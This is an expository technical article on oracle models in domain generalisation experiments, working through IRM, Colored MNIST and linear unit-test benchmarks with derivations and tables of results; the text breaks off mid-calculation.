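# Oracle models as upper bounds in domain generalisation experiments with spurious attributes

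## What an oracle model is in a domain generalisation experiment

Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning concerned with training models to work on data from sources absent from their training. Researchers train a model on data from several environments (also called domains), such as hospitals or regions, each with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, and then test it in another. Many of these experiments also report an oracle model, a reference model given information that the researchers withhold from the methods under test. Papers usually present the oracle's score as the best that a method could achieve, but whether it is depends on what the extra information was.

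The rules of the setting determine which information counts as extra for an oracle model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes domain generalisation from related settings by the data available for training. Domain generalisation allows no data from the test environment, whereas domain adaptation allows unlabelled inputs from it and transfer learning allows labelled examples.

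### Environments, spurious attributes and the worst case

In the standard illustration, used in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), most cows are photographed in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A neural network can do well on these photographs with a simple rule that green means cow and beige means camel, but the rule fails on a cow on a beach. Now suppose that the photographs come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. Grass is good evidence of a cow in both countries, but the strength of that evidence differs between them. The relationship between the animal's shape and the label is the same everywhere.

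Here the background is a spurious attribute, a feature whose relation to the label changes between environments. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines a feature as stable if the probability of the label given that feature is the same in every environment, and as unstable if that probability depends on the environment. A spurious attribute is unstable in this sense, but it can still predict the label very well within any one environment.

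Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), makes no such distinction. It picks the model with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data, and a correct answer lowers that average equally whether the model used the hooves or the grass. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to how images are generated. In its causal model, "core" factors such as the animal determine the label, core and non-core factors together produce the image, and the correlation between core and non-core factors differs from domain to domain. Gradient descent, the usual fitting procedure, tends to learn whichever correlations are strong and simple.

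The formal goal is a worst case. Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its expected loss there. Arjovsky and colleagues seek the predictor that minimises

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment that could arise, including those nobody has observed. No experiment can compute that maximum. In practice, as Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, say, researchers measure the risk in some unseen test environment instead. Much of the confusion about oracles starts with this substitution, because a model can be the best possible in the one test environment and terrible over the whole set.

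An invariant predictor is one that relies only on features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. The definition in Arjovsky and colleagues is that a representation of the input yields an invariant predictor if a single classifier on top of it is optimal in all environments at once. They give a small linear example, which is worth having in full because the rest of this section can be worked out on it:

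$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \quad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \quad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$, a cause of $Y$ (like the animal's shape), and $X_2$, an effect of $Y$ (like the background). The equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$ can differ completely between environments, and the noise in $Y$ can vary within a finite range. A regression on $X_1$ alone has the coefficient 1 in every environment, while a regression on both has the coefficients $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which change with $\sigma^2$. Because $X_2$ can be arbitrarily large in some environment, any linear rule that gives it nonzero weight has unbounded worst-case risk. $X_1$ can also be arbitrarily large, and $Y$ grows with it, so a rule that gives $X_1$ any weight other than 1 has unbounded worst-case risk too. The only linear rule with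 finite worst-case risk is therefore $\hat{Y} = X_1$.

### Four kinds of oracle

The clearest way to sort oracles is by what information each one receives.

| Oracle | Extra information | In the cow-and-camel task |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute-blind | Which attribute is spurious, so that the researcher can remove or randomise it | Photographs with the background cut out, or swapped at random |
| Test-trained | Labelled training data from the test environment | ERM on labelled photographs from the new country |
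| Pooled | Labelled data from the test environment and the training environments together | ERM on photographs from all the countries |
| Group-label | The value of the attribute for training examples | A note with each training photograph: grass or sand |

The attribute-blind oracle is unusual because the researcher has the extra knowledge, while the model gets less input than the models it is compared with. Arjovsky and colleagues used a grayscale model in this role on Colored MNIST, a digit task with misleading colours, where it scored 73% in the test environment. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) instead randomised the spurious features to find what they called the "achievable upper bound" on performance. The practice continues in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), which has a column for each method's gap to a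 grayscale oracle.

Zhang and colleagues' clinical benchmark includes test-trained and pooled oracles, named OracleID and OracleMerged respectively. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in real data, describes close counterparts, the "test-to-test" and "mixed-to-test" settings. Group-label oracles include models trained with Group DRO, a method that puts most weight on the group with the highest loss. A group is a combination of label and attribute, such as cows on sand. Knowing the groups helps, but no theorem shows that the resulting model is optimal in any sense.

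A reader cannot tell from the word "oracle" alone which of these to expect. The Colored MNIST results in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* include both an "Oracle" trained on labelled test-domain data and an "Oracle no adpt." trained on grayscale images. The first shows how well a model can do in the test domain by any means, and the second shows how well it can do there without colour.

In "oracle model selection", the researcher trains an ordinary method on the training environments and uses data from the test environment only to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the result is not an oracle model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow each algorithm 20 evaluations on the test environment, one for each setting tried, and forbid early stopping. The result can be too optimistic, because the choice draws on test data, or too pessimistic, because 20 settings are few. They do not accept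 this as valid benchmarking, and they point out that without some limit on access one could train on the test data, which would make the method a test-trained oracle.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that choosing a model by its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the group it handles worst) should also count as oracle selection, at least for methods that claim to need no group labels, because computing this accuracy requires those labels.

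### What the test-trained oracle guarantees

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of predictors that a given kind of model can represent, and let $t$ be the test environment. With unlimited data, and a fitting procedure that finds the minimum, the test-trained oracle is

$$f_t = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R^t(f), \quad \text{so that} \quad R^t(f_t) \le R^t(g) \ \text{ for every } g \in \mathcal{F}.$$

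This is the only guarantee, and it follows from the definition of a minimum. It holds for any $g$ in $\mathcal{F}$, however $g$ was obtained. That includes invariant predictors in $\mathcal{F}$, which ignore the attribute. It also includes the pooled oracle, which is trained to minimise an average over several environments and so can at best tie with $f_t$ in this one. A method with a larger network or better pretraining lies outside $\mathcal{F}$ and may outperform $f_t$.

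The inequality concerns only environment $t$, so it does not constrain error in other environments. The linear example can illustrate this with training environments that have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, in equal amounts, and a test environment that has $\sigma^2 = 0.5$. A further environment is identical to the test environment except that the attribute is reversed, with $X_2 \leftarrow -Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$. The expected squared errors follow from the equations.

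| Predictor | Weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Risk in the test environment | Risk after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the training environments | 0.063 and 0.938 | 0.881 | 4.514 |
| Test-trained oracle | 0.667 and 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.222 |
| Attribute-blind rule | 1 and 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the test environment, the oracle necessarily has the lowest error. After the reversal, its error is more than twice that of the attribute-blind rule, because its advantage came from $X_2$, which changed.

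Even the local guarantee can fail with finite data. A real oracle minimises the average loss on the available examples, and if the test hospital supplies only a few thousand patients, that average can be a poor estimate of $R^t$. A method trained on far more data from similar hospitals may then beat the oracle at the test hospital. *WILDS* cites the need for large amounts of labelled test data as a drawback of the test-to-test setting, and mixing in training data reduces that need.

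*The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) reports that adding samples from one fixed foreign distribution can reduce error on the target up to a threshold and increase it beyond that. A pooled oracle may therefore perform better or worse than a test-trained one. If it performs better, the likely explanation is that test data was scarce, since it could not do so with unlimited data and the same model class.

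### Splitting the oracle gap

The experiments mostly report accuracy or AUROC rather than risk. Accuracy is the share of examples that the model labels correctly. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the model tends to rank negative cases above positive ones, as happens when it relies on an attribute whose correlation with the label has reversed. AUROC suits rare outcomes better than accuracy does. On a ward where one patient in ten dies, a model that predicts survival for everybody has 90% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5. Training doesn't directly optimise either score, so with a restricted model class the predictor with the lowest loss may not have the highest accuracy. The guarantee carries over fully to these scores only when the class is rich enough to contain the true probability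 of the label given the input.

The oracle gap is the difference between an oracle's score and a method's score in the same test environment. Let $S$ be the score there, $T$ the test-trained oracle, $M$ the method and $B$ the best predictor that cannot use the attribute. Then

$$S(T) - S(M) = \underbrace{[S(B) - S(M)]}_{\text{shortfall}} + \underbrace{[S(T) - S(B)]}_{\text{local value}}.$$

The equation holds for any three numbers because $S(B)$ cancels, so its usefulness depends entirely on the choice of $B$. Only the shortfall can reflect a failure to ignore the attribute. The local value measures how much the attribute helps in this particular environment, and an invariant predictor gives up that gain by design.

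In the linear example, the ERM model's risk exceeds the oracle's by 0.548, of which 0.381 is shortfall and 0.167 is local value. (Lower risk is better, so the subtractions are reversed.) Even a perfect invariant predictor's risk would exceed the oracle's by 0.167, and a method could close that gap only by using $X_2$.

A small gap can be more misleading than a large one. When the test environment has $\sigma^2 = 10$, one of the training values, the ERM model has a risk of 0.918 and the oracle has a risk of 0.909. The gap is under 0.01, which looks like near-perfect generalisation, but the attribute-blind rule has a risk of 10. The shortfall is about −9.08 and the local value is about 9.09. They almost cancel because the ERM model's use of $X_2$ is close to optimal for this environment. An attribute-blind oracle is therefore an upper bound on performance only for predictors that ignore the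 attribute. Other predictors can outperform it, and a method that does so has probably used the attribute.

With real data the split is less exact. The shortfall also includes ordinary weaknesses, such as a network's failure to learn the shape of a camel properly. Researchers also often train their attribute-blind model on the training environments, so the difference between it and a test-trained oracle includes both the attribute's local value and the effect of everything else peculiar to the test environment, such as different scanners or a different mix of patients. The linear example avoids this only because the coefficient on $X_1$ is 1 in every environment.

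Leaving out a covariate whose relationship with the outcome varies between environments protects against shifts, but it can reduce accuracy. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, note that predictors built on causes alone are optimal in the worst case when the possible shifts are rich enough, but that others can be more accurate when shifts are bounded. In their running example, the outcome is $Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon$, where $C_1$ is unobserved, and the covariate $X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$ serves as a proxy for $C_1$. The terms $C_1$, $C_2$, $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_X$ are independent, each with variance 1. Predicting from $C_2$ alone gives an expected squared error of 2, and adding the proxy reduces it to 1.5. If a new environment then adds noise of variance $\delta^2$ to $X$, the error of the same rule becomes $1.5 + \delta^2/4$, so leaving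 $X$ out gives a larger error whenever $\delta^2$ is below 2.

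## Colored MNIST: an oracle that cannot see colour

Colored MNIST is a synthetic task in which the researcher sets exactly how informative the spurious attribute is in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. They put every image through four steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
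2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, and flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the image red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Colour therefore matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. The digit matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. A digit's shape doesn't show whether step 2 flipped its label, so the expected accuracy of a model that uses only shape is at most 75%.

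The colour code is the final label, sometimes flipped, and depends on the digit only through that label. Colour therefore gives information about the label that the digit doesn't, including on images where the digit is misleading. If the colour code were derived from the preliminary label instead, a model that could already classify the digit would gain nothing from colour.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and reported mean accuracy over ten runs.

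| Model | Training environments (%) | Test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Grayscale oracle | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Random guessing (hypothetical) | 50 | 50 |
| Optimal invariant model (hypothetical) | 75 | 75 |

The ERM model does far worse than guessing in the test environment because it classifies mainly by colour. A rule that used colour alone would score 85% on average in the training environments and 10% in the test environment. No rule based on the digit and the colour can beat 85% on fresh images from the two training environments, so the model presumably reached 87.4% partly by memorising some training labels.

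The grayscale oracle is an ERM model trained on the same images without their colours. Its score barely changes between training and test, since the environments differ only in colour. It falls two points short of 75% in the test environment because it misclassifies some digits. A network that puts a digit in the correct half of the range with probability $r$ matches the noisy label with probability $0.75r + 0.25(1-r)$, so a score of 73.0% corresponds to $r = 0.96$.

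### The IRM objective

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total training risk. Requiring one classifier to be optimal in every training environment adds an optimisation problem for each environment, which makes the method impractical for neural networks, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced this constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

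Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, which outputs one number per image. The multiplier $w$ is fixed at 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The derivative is zero when scaling all the outputs up or down slightly would not reduce the loss in environment $e$. This version is called IRMv1.

Colored MNIST shows why the penalty discourages the use of colour. Suppose the network outputs log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the label is 1. For a model that uses only colour, the best output for a red image is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in the first training environment and $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ in the second. No single output is best in both, so the penalty is always positive. For a model that uses only the digit, the best output for a 7 is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ in both environments, so the penalty can be zero.

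Arjovsky and colleagues say that the grayscale oracle outperforms IRM "only slightly". The difference in the test environment is 6.1 points, and the reported scores allow a rough estimate of how much of it is due to colour. Any fixed predictor's accuracy in an environment with flip probability $p$ is

$$A(p) = (1-p)\,G + p\,H,$$

where $G$ is its accuracy on images whose colour matches the label and $H$ is its accuracy on the others. This is a straight line in $p$, so two points determine it. The average flip probability is 0.15 in training and 0.9 in the test environment, and the line through IRM's two scores gives 69.0% at $p = 0.5$, where colour is random. The same calculation gives 73.3% for the grayscale oracle. About four of the six points would therefore remain with random colours, which suggests that most of the difference comes from poorer classification of the digits. The estimate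 is rough, because memorisation can raise the training scores.

### An oracle trained on the test environment

Arjovsky and colleagues did not report a test-trained oracle for Colored MNIST, but its ideal score can be calculated from how the dataset was constructed, assuming unlimited data and a network that classifies the digits perfectly.

In the test environment, the digit indicates the correct label with odds of 3 to 1. The colour matches the label only 10% of the time, so reversing the colour's association from training gives the correct label with odds of 9 to 1. The digit and the colour are independent given the label, so these odds multiply. When the digit and the reversed colour agree, the odds are 27 to 1 in favour of the label they indicate. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 3 in favour of the reversed colour. The oracle should therefore always predict label 1 for green and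 label 0 for red, with the digit changing only its confidence.

The table gives the resulting accuracies, including those for an environment with random colours.

| Rule | First training environment (%) | Second training environment (%) | Test environment (%) | Random colour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Colour, as in training | 80 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Reversed colour (test-trained oracle) | 20 | 10 | 90 | 50 |

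The test-trained oracle has the highest score in the test environment but scores at or below chance in the other three. It depends on colour even more than the ERM model does, but in the opposite direction. Measured against its 90% score, IRM's oracle gap would be 23.1 points. If the grayscale oracle serves as the attribute-blind reference, 17.0 of those points reflect how much colour helps in the test environment.

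This makes the choice of oracle unusually important on Colored MNIST. Reporting only the test-trained oracle would suggest that most of IRM's improvement is still to come, when an invariant predictor can beat IRM by at most 8.1 points.

### A pooled oracle depends on the mixture

A pooled oracle trains on all three environments together, so what it learns about colour depends on how many images each environment supplies. Zhang and colleagues give these numbers for their version of the dataset, which has 25,000 images in each training environment and 10,000 in the test environment. The flip probability in the pooled data is

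$$\bar p = \frac{25{,}000 \times 0.2 + 25{,}000 \times 0.1 + 10{,}000 \times 0.9}{60{,}000} = 0.275.$$

Colour matches the label in 72.5% of the pooled images, and the digit matches it in 75%. The best rule for the pooled data therefore follows the digit whenever the two disagree, and it scores 75% in every environment. However, they disagree on about 39% of the pooled images, and the digit is right on only 53% of those, so a network trained on finite data might well follow colour on some of them.

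The result depends on the number of test images. With $n$ test images and the same 50,000 training images, the pooled flip probability is $(7{,}500 + 0.9n)/(50{,}000 + n)$. The digit is better evidence of the label than colour only when this probability is between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Test images in the pool | Best pooled rule | Accuracy in the test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 7,700 | Colour, as in training | 10 |
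| About 7,700 to 200,000 | Digit | 75 |
| More than 200,000 | Reversed colour | 90 |

The last row needs more images than MNIST contains, but a researcher could get the same effect by giving the test images more weight. With 5,000 test images, the ideal pooled oracle would score 10% in the test environment, lower than the ERM model's 17.1%. With 10,000, it would look perfectly invariant, although nothing in its training rewards invariance.

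Zhang and colleagues found evidence that networks switch between cues near the point where the two are equally strong. With the average colour flip probability fixed at 0.15, test accuracy dropped markedly once the label noise exceeded 0.15. With the label noise fixed at 0.25, test accuracy rose once the average flip probability exceeded 0.25. The pattern was clearest when they chose models using data from the training environments.

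### Tuning on the test environment

Arjovsky and colleagues also used the test environment to choose IRM's settings, so its 66.9% is a result of oracle model selection. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), Arjovsky's team tried IRM networks with random settings and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, while the settings for ERM were arbitrary. Kamath and colleagues consider this a significant advantage for IRM.

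On validation data from the training environments, the colour rule scores 85% and the digit rule scores 75%. A researcher who keeps the model with the highest validation accuracy will therefore reject a perfect invariant predictor.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the effect by running the same methods on Colored MNIST with three ways of choosing the settings.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM (%) | IRM (%) |
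|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM did no better than ERM when settings were chosen using held-out training images. Choosing them using test images instead raised IRM's accuracy by 18.4 points and ERM's by 6.5.

These figures are not directly comparable with those of Arjovsky and colleagues, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each of the three environments as the test environment in turn and averaged the results. The 52.0% for ERM probably reflects this averaging rather than guessing. When the test environment is one of the two with a low flip probability, the training data includes the environment with reversed colours. The pooled flip probability is then about one half, so colour is nearly uninformative, and the best rule uses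 the digit and scores 75%. When the reversed environment is the test environment, the rule that best fits the training data uses colour and scores 10% on the test data. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53.3, close to the reported figure.

By the same reasoning, if IRM scored 75% in each of the two easier environments, it must have scored about 61% in the reversed one to average 70.2%. Under the same assumption, ERM's 58.5% average would correspond to about 26% in the reversed environment.

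Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result in their appendix on Colored MNIST. No method significantly outperformed ERM when they selected models with data from the training environments, and gains appeared only when they selected on the test environment. Some methods outperformed ERM even when both training environments had the same flip probability, so that no difference between environments could teach a method that colour is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to early stopping based on the validation score and to random variation between small batches of training data. This is good evidence that a method can approach the grayscale oracle for reasons unrelated to its invariance penalty.

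*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* proposes testing each trained model on several environments, because settings that suit one test environment may not suit the others. Its experiments used DomainNet, which contains images in six styles such as sketches and paintings, and NICO++, which contains photographs with different surroundings. In one group of three DomainNet styles, choosing settings with test data improved average accuracy by 0.82 points with one test environment per model and by 0.53 points with three. In one group of NICO++ environments, the gain fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points.

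These gains are far smaller than IRM's 18.4 points on Colored MNIST, and more test environments would probably help less there. If an environment with random colours were added, for example, the selection data would still favour the digit rule over the colour rule. It would still show that colour is unreliable, which the method is supposed to learn from the training environments.

### Where IRM fails with cleaner labels

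Even with unlimited data, IRMv1's penalty is weaker than the constraint it replaces. Kamath and colleagues showed this with a two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first input, $X_1$, represents the digit and differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$, the label noise. The second input, $X_2$, represents colour and differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta$, which varies between environments. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and $Y$.

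Two numbers determine a predictor that treats the two labels symmetrically. Let $a$ be its output when the digit and the colour both indicate $+1$, and $b$ its output when the digit indicates $+1$ but the colour indicates $-1$. A predictor that ignores colour has $a = b$.

The full IRM constraint allows only two predictors in this setting: one that always outputs zero, and one that uses only the digit. The penalty in IRMv1 requires only that no rescaling of the output would reduce the loss. For this loss the requirement is $\mathbb{E}[(\Phi - Y)\Phi] = 0$ in each environment. Writing it out for two environments with different values of $\beta$ gives the equations

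$$a^2 + b^2 = (1-2\alpha)(a+b), \qquad (1-2\alpha)(a^2-b^2) = a-b.$$

If $a = b$, the solutions are $0$ and $1-2\alpha$, the same two predictors that the full constraint allows. If $a \neq b$, the second equation gives $a + b = 1/(1-2\alpha)$, and the first then gives $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. These have real solutions with $a \neq b$ only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.146. Colored MNIST has 25% label noise, which is above this threshold, so the weaker requirement also allows only these two predictors. With label noise below the threshold, predictors that use colour also satisfy the weaker requirement.

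Kamath and colleagues give an example with $\alpha = 0.1$, training environments with $\beta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and a test environment with $\beta = 0.9$. "Scalar IRM" in the table is the limit of IRMv1 as the penalty weight grows, where the requirement holds exactly.

| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Training loss, $\beta = 0.2$ | Training loss, $\beta = 0.25$ | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
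| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Scalar IRM depends on colour more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. More training environments of the same kind would not help, because the requirement is linear in $\beta$, so a predictor that satisfies it in two environments satisfies it in all of them. Scalar IRM picks the permitted predictor with the lowest training loss. Kamath and colleagues found that this is the colour-dependent one whenever the average training $\beta$ is at most 0.28.

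Comparing accuracies would not reveal this failure. Both $a$ and $b$ are positive for all three predictors, so each always predicts the label that the digit indicates. All three therefore have 90% accuracy in every environment, the same as an ideal grayscale oracle. They differ in their confidence, which affects the loss but not the accuracy. An oracle gap of zero in accuracy therefore does not show that a method has learned to ignore the attribute.

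The failure was milder in trained networks. On the original Colored MNIST task, Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM across 100 runs with random settings. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the two methods had about the same test loss, although the two-bit analysis predicts a higher loss for IRMv1. The predicted difference became more apparent with an architecture that processes digit and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

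Sampling error can also make scalar IRM fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which scalar IRM learns the digit rule and changed their noise levels by up to half a percentage point to imitate finite samples. Scalar IRM then learned to output zero for every image, because no useful predictor satisfied the requirement exactly in all three environments.

### Whether 75% is a ceiling

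The 75% in the original table is an upper bound on accuracy for models that ignore colour. The bound for models that use colour depends on how many environments are counted and whether the model can adapt.

If a model must stay fixed and do well at every flip probability, 75% is the best possible worst-case accuracy. This follows from the straight line $A(p)$. The flip probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from 0.5, so for any fixed predictor

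$$A(0.1) + A(0.9) = 2A(0.5) \le 150\%.$$

The inequality holds because colour is useless at $p = 0.5$, so a predictor can do no better there than use the digit. A fixed predictor that scores above 75% in the test environment must therefore score below 75% in the second training environment. The test-trained oracle is an extreme case, scoring 90% in the test environment and 10% in the second training environment. Reporting both scores in a benchmark would make it possible to identify a method that had beaten the grayscale oracle by using reversed colour.

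A model that can adapt avoids this trade-off. It can use colour one way in one environment and the opposite way in another, if it can infer which way is right. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proposes adapting without labels from the test environment, by using an invariant model's predictions to learn how to use the unstable features.

Colored MNIST has the properties that such a method needs, and a short calculation shows why it can work. Suppose that a model has learned the digit rule and knows that this rule is right 75% of the time. In a new environment it can count how often the colour and the digit indicate the same label, which requires only unlabelled images. The expected rate of agreement is

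$$0.75(1-p) + 0.25p = 0.75 - 0.5p.$$

In the test environment this is 30%, and solving for $p$ gives 0.9. The model can then reverse its use of colour and reach 90% accuracy, the same as the ideal test-trained oracle, without using any test labels. With 10,000 images, the standard error of the estimate of $p$ is about 0.01, so sampling error matters little.

An adaptive model of this kind would use colour only if the estimated $p$ was below 0.25 or above 0.75, and would otherwise use the digit. With a good estimate, its accuracy would be at least 75% in every environment, and higher wherever colour predicts the label better than the digit does, as in all three environments of Colored MNIST. Its worst-case accuracy over all flip probabilities would still be 75%.

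The calculation assumes that the digit rule is as accurate in the new environment as it was in training, and that the digit and the colour are independent given the label. Both assumptions hold here by construction. If the label noise rose to 45% in the new environment while colour stayed random, agreement would still be 50% and the model would correctly treat colour as uninformative. But if colour had a flip probability of 0.1 with the same label noise, agreement would be 54%, and the model would estimate a flip probability of 0.42. It would then ignore colour and score 55%, when colour alone would have given 90%.

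Adaptation also requires images from the test environment, which strict domain generalisation does not allow. An adaptive method's score should be compared with the grayscale oracle's before the method has seen those images, and with the test-trained oracle's afterwards.

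## Linear test problems: an oracle trained on shuffled spurious features

The test environment of Colored MNIST reverses the relation between colour and label, so a model can score well there by using colour the opposite way. The six linear test problems of Aubin and colleagues prevent this by making the spurious attribute useless at test time. By default, each problem has three environments with 10,000 examples each. Every example has five invariant and five spurious input features.

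The test data come from the same three environments as the training data, but Aubin and colleagues randomly shuffle the spurious features across examples within each environment. Their oracle is an ERM model trained and validated on data shuffled in the same way. Unlike the grayscale oracle, it still receives the attribute as an input, but the attribute is noise.

### Why the shuffled oracle is a ceiling

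Shuffling keeps the distribution of the spurious features but makes them independent of the label and of the invariant features. The effect is easy to see in the earlier regression with one cause $X_1$ and one effect $X_2$. If $\tilde X_2$ is the shuffled effect, the rule $aX_1 + b\tilde X_2$ has the risk

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - aX_1 - b\tilde X_2)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Y-aX_1)^2] + b^2\,\mathbb{E}[X_2^2].$$

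Any nonzero weight $b$ adds error. In the environment with $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, shuffling raises the ERM model's risk from 0.881 to 2.697. It also raises the risk of the oracle trained on unshuffled data from that environment, from 0.333 to 0.778. The attribute-blind rule's risk stays at 0.500, which is now the lowest of the three.

Shuffling makes the attribute useless for prediction in the test data, so the whole oracle gap is shortfall. The oracle effectively ignores the attribute and trains on the same distribution as the test data. Apart from sampling error and imperfect training, no linear model can beat its score, even one that uses the attribute. On unshuffled data, a model that uses the attribute could score higher than the oracle.

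A result of Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, connects this ceiling to the worst case. Their condition is that every possible environment has a counterpart in which the full input is no more informative about the label than the invariant features are. They illustrate it with a dog on grass and the same dog in front of a studio screen. Shuffling produces such a counterpart. Let $\tilde e$ be the shuffled version of environment $e$, and let $f^*$ be the best predictor that uses only the invariant features. For any predictor $f$,

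$$\max\{R^e(f),\, R^{\tilde e}(f)\} \;\ge\; R^{\tilde e}(f) \;\ge\; R^{\tilde e}(f^*) = R^e(f^*).$$

A predictor that uses the attribute can beat $f^*$ in the original environment, but not in both.

### The three problems and their rotated versions

Example 1 extends the earlier regression on one cause and one effect to five of each. The oracle's squared errors in the three environments are 0.05, 11.27 and 19.93. These are almost exactly $5\sigma^2$ for $\sigma = 0.1$, $1.5$ and $2$, which would be the variance of the noise in the target, so the oracle has essentially no room to improve. (The match requires reading the published variances as standard deviations and dropping a scaling factor from the published equations.)

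Example 2 is a numerical version of the cow-and-camel task. Five animal features start close to +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and Aubin and colleagues then multiply them by 0.01. Five background features are close to +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and are not scaled. The usual pairing of animal and background holds for 95%, 97% and 99% of examples in the three environments, and the share of cows is 30%, 50% and 70%. The label depends only on the sign of the summed animal features, so a model can reach zero error without using the background.

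Example 3 has a small invariant margin, since the invariant features have means of only +0.1 or −0.1, depending on the label, in every environment. The spurious features also have opposite means for the two labels, but these are typically around 1 in size, and Aubin and colleagues draw them afresh for each environment. Within one environment, the spurious features separate the labels almost perfectly, while classifying by the invariant features produces some errors. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best attribute-blind error is 1.3%, which agrees with Koyama and Yamaguchi's oracle error of 0.01. Aubin and colleagues report 0.00, so their settings may have differed slightly.

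Each problem also has a scrambled version, marked "s", in which a fixed random rotation mixes all ten features, so a method cannot succeed by picking out individual inputs.

The table gives the test errors in the first environment, E0, averaged over 50 repetitions. They are squared errors for Examples 1 and 1s and error rates for the rest. IGA penalises differences between the environments' loss gradients, and ANDMask updates a weight only when the gradients of most environments have the same sign for that weight.

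| Problem | Oracle | ERM | IRMv1 | IGA | ANDMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.05 | 1.62 | 0.20 | 4.47 | 0.11 |
| Example 1s | 0.05 | 1.61 | 0.19 | 4.55 | 0.07 |
| Example 2 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Example 2s | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Example 3 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Example 3s | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Only IRMv1 and ANDMask come close to the oracle, and only on Example 1. The gap depends on the environment. IRMv1's error is four times the oracle's in E0 but only 7% higher in the noisiest environment (21.27 against 19.93).

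On Example 2, every method does worse in E0 than a rule that always answers "camel", which would be wrong 30% of the time. A rule that used only the background would have error rates of 0.43, 0.50 and 0.42 in the three shuffled environments. IRMv1's error rates are the same to two decimal places, so it probably learned that rule.

### What the gap measures

The oracle has an easier fitting problem on Example 2, so the gap there may not be due only to a failure to discover which features are invariant. Aubin and colleagues point out that reaching zero error with the animal features requires large weights, which are hard to learn with gradient descent or under most forms of regularisation.

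A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let $A$ be the log-odds that the animal features contribute towards the correct label, and let $B$ be the log-odds that the background contributes towards the label it usually accompanies. Ignoring noise, the correct label gets $A + B$ when animal and background match and $A - B$ when they don't. They match in 97% of the pooled training data, so the average logistic loss is

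$$0.97\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{-(A+B)}\right) + 0.03\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{-(A-B)}\right).$$

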